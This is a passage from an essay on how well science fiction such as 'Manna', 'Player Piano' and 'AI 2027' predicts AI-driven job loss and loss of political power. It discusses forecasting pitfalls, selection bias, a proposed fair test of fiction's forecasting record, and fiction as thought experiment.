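A reader who finds every step plausible may think the ending is probable, but on these figures its chance is about one in three. If the reader also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the events, if they happen, will all happen by 2050, the chance of the ending by then is under 7%.

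The same arithmetic can make almost any forecast look very unlikely if it is split into enough steps. Each step's chance should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses in one area weaken resistance in others, the later steps may deserve more than 80%. The 33% also covers only one route. People could instead lose their vote because a committee controls the best AI, as nearly happens in *AI 2027*. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome reached by one sequence of likely steps above an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example of the second kind is the failure of a plan. The decline in *Manna* could likewise be prevented by a strike, a new party or a shortage of chips.

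They also found a partial remedy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. The share fell to 25% when people were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when they also had to say first how many were over 55. Readers of *Manna* could similarly imagine 100 countries whose restaurants adopt the software and estimate how many end up with terrafoam.

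### The stories people remember

Even a good record of prediction would mean little if people mainly remember the stories that seem to have come true. Because software now directs warehouse staff, readers have much more reason to go back to *Manna* than to a story from the same year whose machines resemble nothing built since.

Some stories will predict the future well by luck alone. Suppose that writers publish 1,000 stories, each making ten predictions, and that each prediction has a one-in-ten chance of coming true. About 13 of the stories will get four or more right. Later readers who know only those 13 will think their writers had unusual insight. Selective memory can also make a single book look prophetic, as when readers of *Player Piano* remember the machinist whose movements are recorded on tape but forget that American employment went on to triple.

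A fairer test would choose the stories before anyone looked at how they had turned out. It could run like this:

1. Take every issue of several fiction magazines from 1930 to 1975, along with publishers' lists of novels for the same years. Draw stories at random until there are 200 in which machines do as their commanders want. Starting from famous titles would bring the problem back.
2. Have two readers separately write down what each story implies about work, income and power, in a form that someone could check. One entry might be that within 25 years, recordings of a skilled worker's movements will put other workers in the trade out of a job.
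3. Give these statements to a second team without titles or authors. Mix in the opposites of some of them, and real forecasts that economists and engineers published in the same years. A scorer who accepts both a statement and its opposite is being too generous.
4. Count how many statements had come true after 25 years and after 50, and compare the stories with the forecasts.
5. Work backwards as well. List the largest changes in working life from histories of the period, and count how many of the stories contain any of them. Vonnegut would lose marks here for missing the growth in women's employment.

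The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasts, would be unfair to fiction. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Novelists don't give probabilities. If each of their statements were treated as a certain forecast and a fifth came true, the score would be 0.8, whereas someone who had said 20% every time would score 0.16. A simple count of the statements that came true doesn't assume that the novelists were certain.

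The test would still have weaknesses. The first readers would know how history went, which would affect the statements they noticed. Statements about purpose would be hard to mark, since historians would disagree about whether people had become less useful or only felt less useful. But the test would show whether stories predict better than chance and better than the experts of their day, which examples chosen afterwards cannot show.

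### Stories as thought experiments

The value of fiction doesn't depend on how well it predicts. In *Understanding* (1993), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that experiments and works of art both draw attention to some of their own features so that people can examine them. A famous physics experiment highlights the constant speed of light, and a Jackson Pollock painting highlights the thickness of paint. On this view, thought experiments are fictions that serve science, and novels are thought experiments that serve art.

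Her later version is more exact. An experimenter holds some conditions fixed, removes distractions and sees what follows, and a novelist can do the same by "contriving situations and manipulating circumstances". *Player Piano* is a good example, because Vonnegut holds income steady, takes away only the work and shows what remains. Hussam and Kelley's team later did much the same with real refugees.

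Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject Elgin's account. They argue that a thought experiment works because it removes irrelevant details, and that fiction is full of them. They cite research in which factors that should not matter, such as a victim's nationality or the order of the questions, changed people's moral judgements, including those of professional philosophers. A novel contains far more of these influences than a short philosophical puzzle does. In *Player Piano*, for example, Rudy Hertz is a proud, deaf old man who buys music for the manager who recorded him, but a less likeable machinist would have lost just as much.

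*Manna* has another problem as an experiment, because Brain changes more than who owns the robots. His two societies have similar robots, and the Australians own theirs in equal shares, but they also have computers in their necks and referees who can stop a crime in progress. If Australia is happier, a reader can't tell how much of that is due to equal shares.

Borstner and Todorović accept that a careful reader can take a thought experiment out of a story and test it on its own. Putting *Manna*'s wages into the bargaining formula is one such test. It shows that pay drops to the minimum only if workers can no longer bargain, a condition Brain left partly implicit.

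*The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) argues, by contrast, that long, moving narratives with seemingly irrelevant details let readers appraise the consequences of an idea better than a bare thought experiment can. Both views can be right, because they concern different judgements. Details such as the Hagstrohms' broken washing machine help a reader understand what an outcome would be like to live through, but they also make the reader worse at judging how likely that outcome is.

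A more general objection is that fiction teaches only what readers already know and offers no evidence or argument for anything else. Aydin (2020), a master's thesis on learning from literature, replies that readers build a working model of the situation as they read, and so use knowledge they had never put into words. This seems true of the repair shop in Homestead. Most people know that a town needs only so many repairmen, but few would have thought of it before telling a machinist to open a shop.

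### What a measure of output leaves out

A story can also point to a harm that the usual statistics miss. In Ilium the factories produce more than ever and living standards have risen, so a report on output and consumption would be very positive. It would leave out Wanda Hagstrohm's loss, because national accounts count the purchase of a washing machine as a gain but don't count the unpaid housework it replaces. The story doesn't prove that real people feel as Wanda does, but it gives researchers a reason to ask them. Studies of unemployment now commonly include questions about daily structure and feeling useful.

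Some scholars of science fiction similarly value it because it lets the public examine possible futures together. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, describes this hopeful view as close to orthodox in the field. On this view, stories bring people with different experience into debates about AI, help them dismiss unfounded fears, and lead them to consider others that sound far-fetched.

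Walton doubts that stories can show much about the future, and suggests that science fiction may sometimes be an especially bad place to think about it. The essay looks mainly at short fiction from the decade before 2024. Most of it returns to old questions, such as whether a machine can feel or will rebel, and hardly touches on how machine learning works. Despite its title, Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018) is about robots that build a space elevator and then revolt. Walton argues that describing harm as an uprising makes it hard to convey lost skills, surveillance, technological unemployment and widening inequality, because no rebel causes them.

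The essay opens with a parable about a place where massacres happen every day and storytellers write about weapons with inner lives. The storytellers worry that "we" might lose control of the weapons, a "we" that includes both the killers and the people being killed. I. J. Good's "us", who were to keep the machine docile, is ambiguous in the same way. Walton's criticism does not apply to *Manna* or *Player Piano*, which are about exactly the harms on that list. But Walton's sample suggests that such stories are unusual, so a public that relied on recent science fiction to think about the future would mostly be thinking about things other than those harms.

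A vivid scene can also lead lawmakers to address the wrong problem. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* will want an off switch, which is no help against a machine that is doing what its owner wants. Someone thinking of Canis will want a human to approve each dismissal. California's bill on automated dismissal would require something like that, though nothing suggests that its sponsors had read Brain. The bill would not address low pay. Firing makes a better scene than a stagnant wage, but stagnant wages probably affect many more people.

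### One claim, both ways

A single possible case in which machines obey and people still lose power is enough to show that obedience does not guarantee that people keep power. Similarly, wearing a seat belt does not guarantee surviving a crash, even though most people who wear one survive.

The American half of *Manna* is meant to show that such a future is possible, but a story can show that only if its steps hold together, and Brain never explains why voters allow it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* holds together better, because its committee gets control of the best AI before most people have lost anything they would notice, and the law it relies on exists. But the story ends before people lose power, so the reader has to supply the last step, in which a few committee members use an obedient machine to end elections. That step is consistent with the rest of the story. It also has some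 historical precedent, since armies that obeyed their commanders have kept dictators in office. A machine that obeys as reliably as a loyal soldier could presumably do the same.

So the claim is safe but modest. It leaves open whether obedient machines would leave people without power in one country out of a hundred or in ninety. More stories would not settle that, because a novelist can write a convincing ending of either kind, as Bloch did with Citrini's premise. The likelihood depends on things outside the stories, such as who owns the machines, whether governments still need taxes from wages, and how well unions and courts hold up.

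A story can show even less about when changes will happen. Its events have to fit within its characters' lifetimes, and Jacob Lewis has to be young enough at the end to enjoy Australia. Brain's earlier edition had robots doing most manual jobs soon after 2023. The order of events may still be worth taking seriously, because a reader can judge whether each step makes the next one easier without knowing when either will happen.
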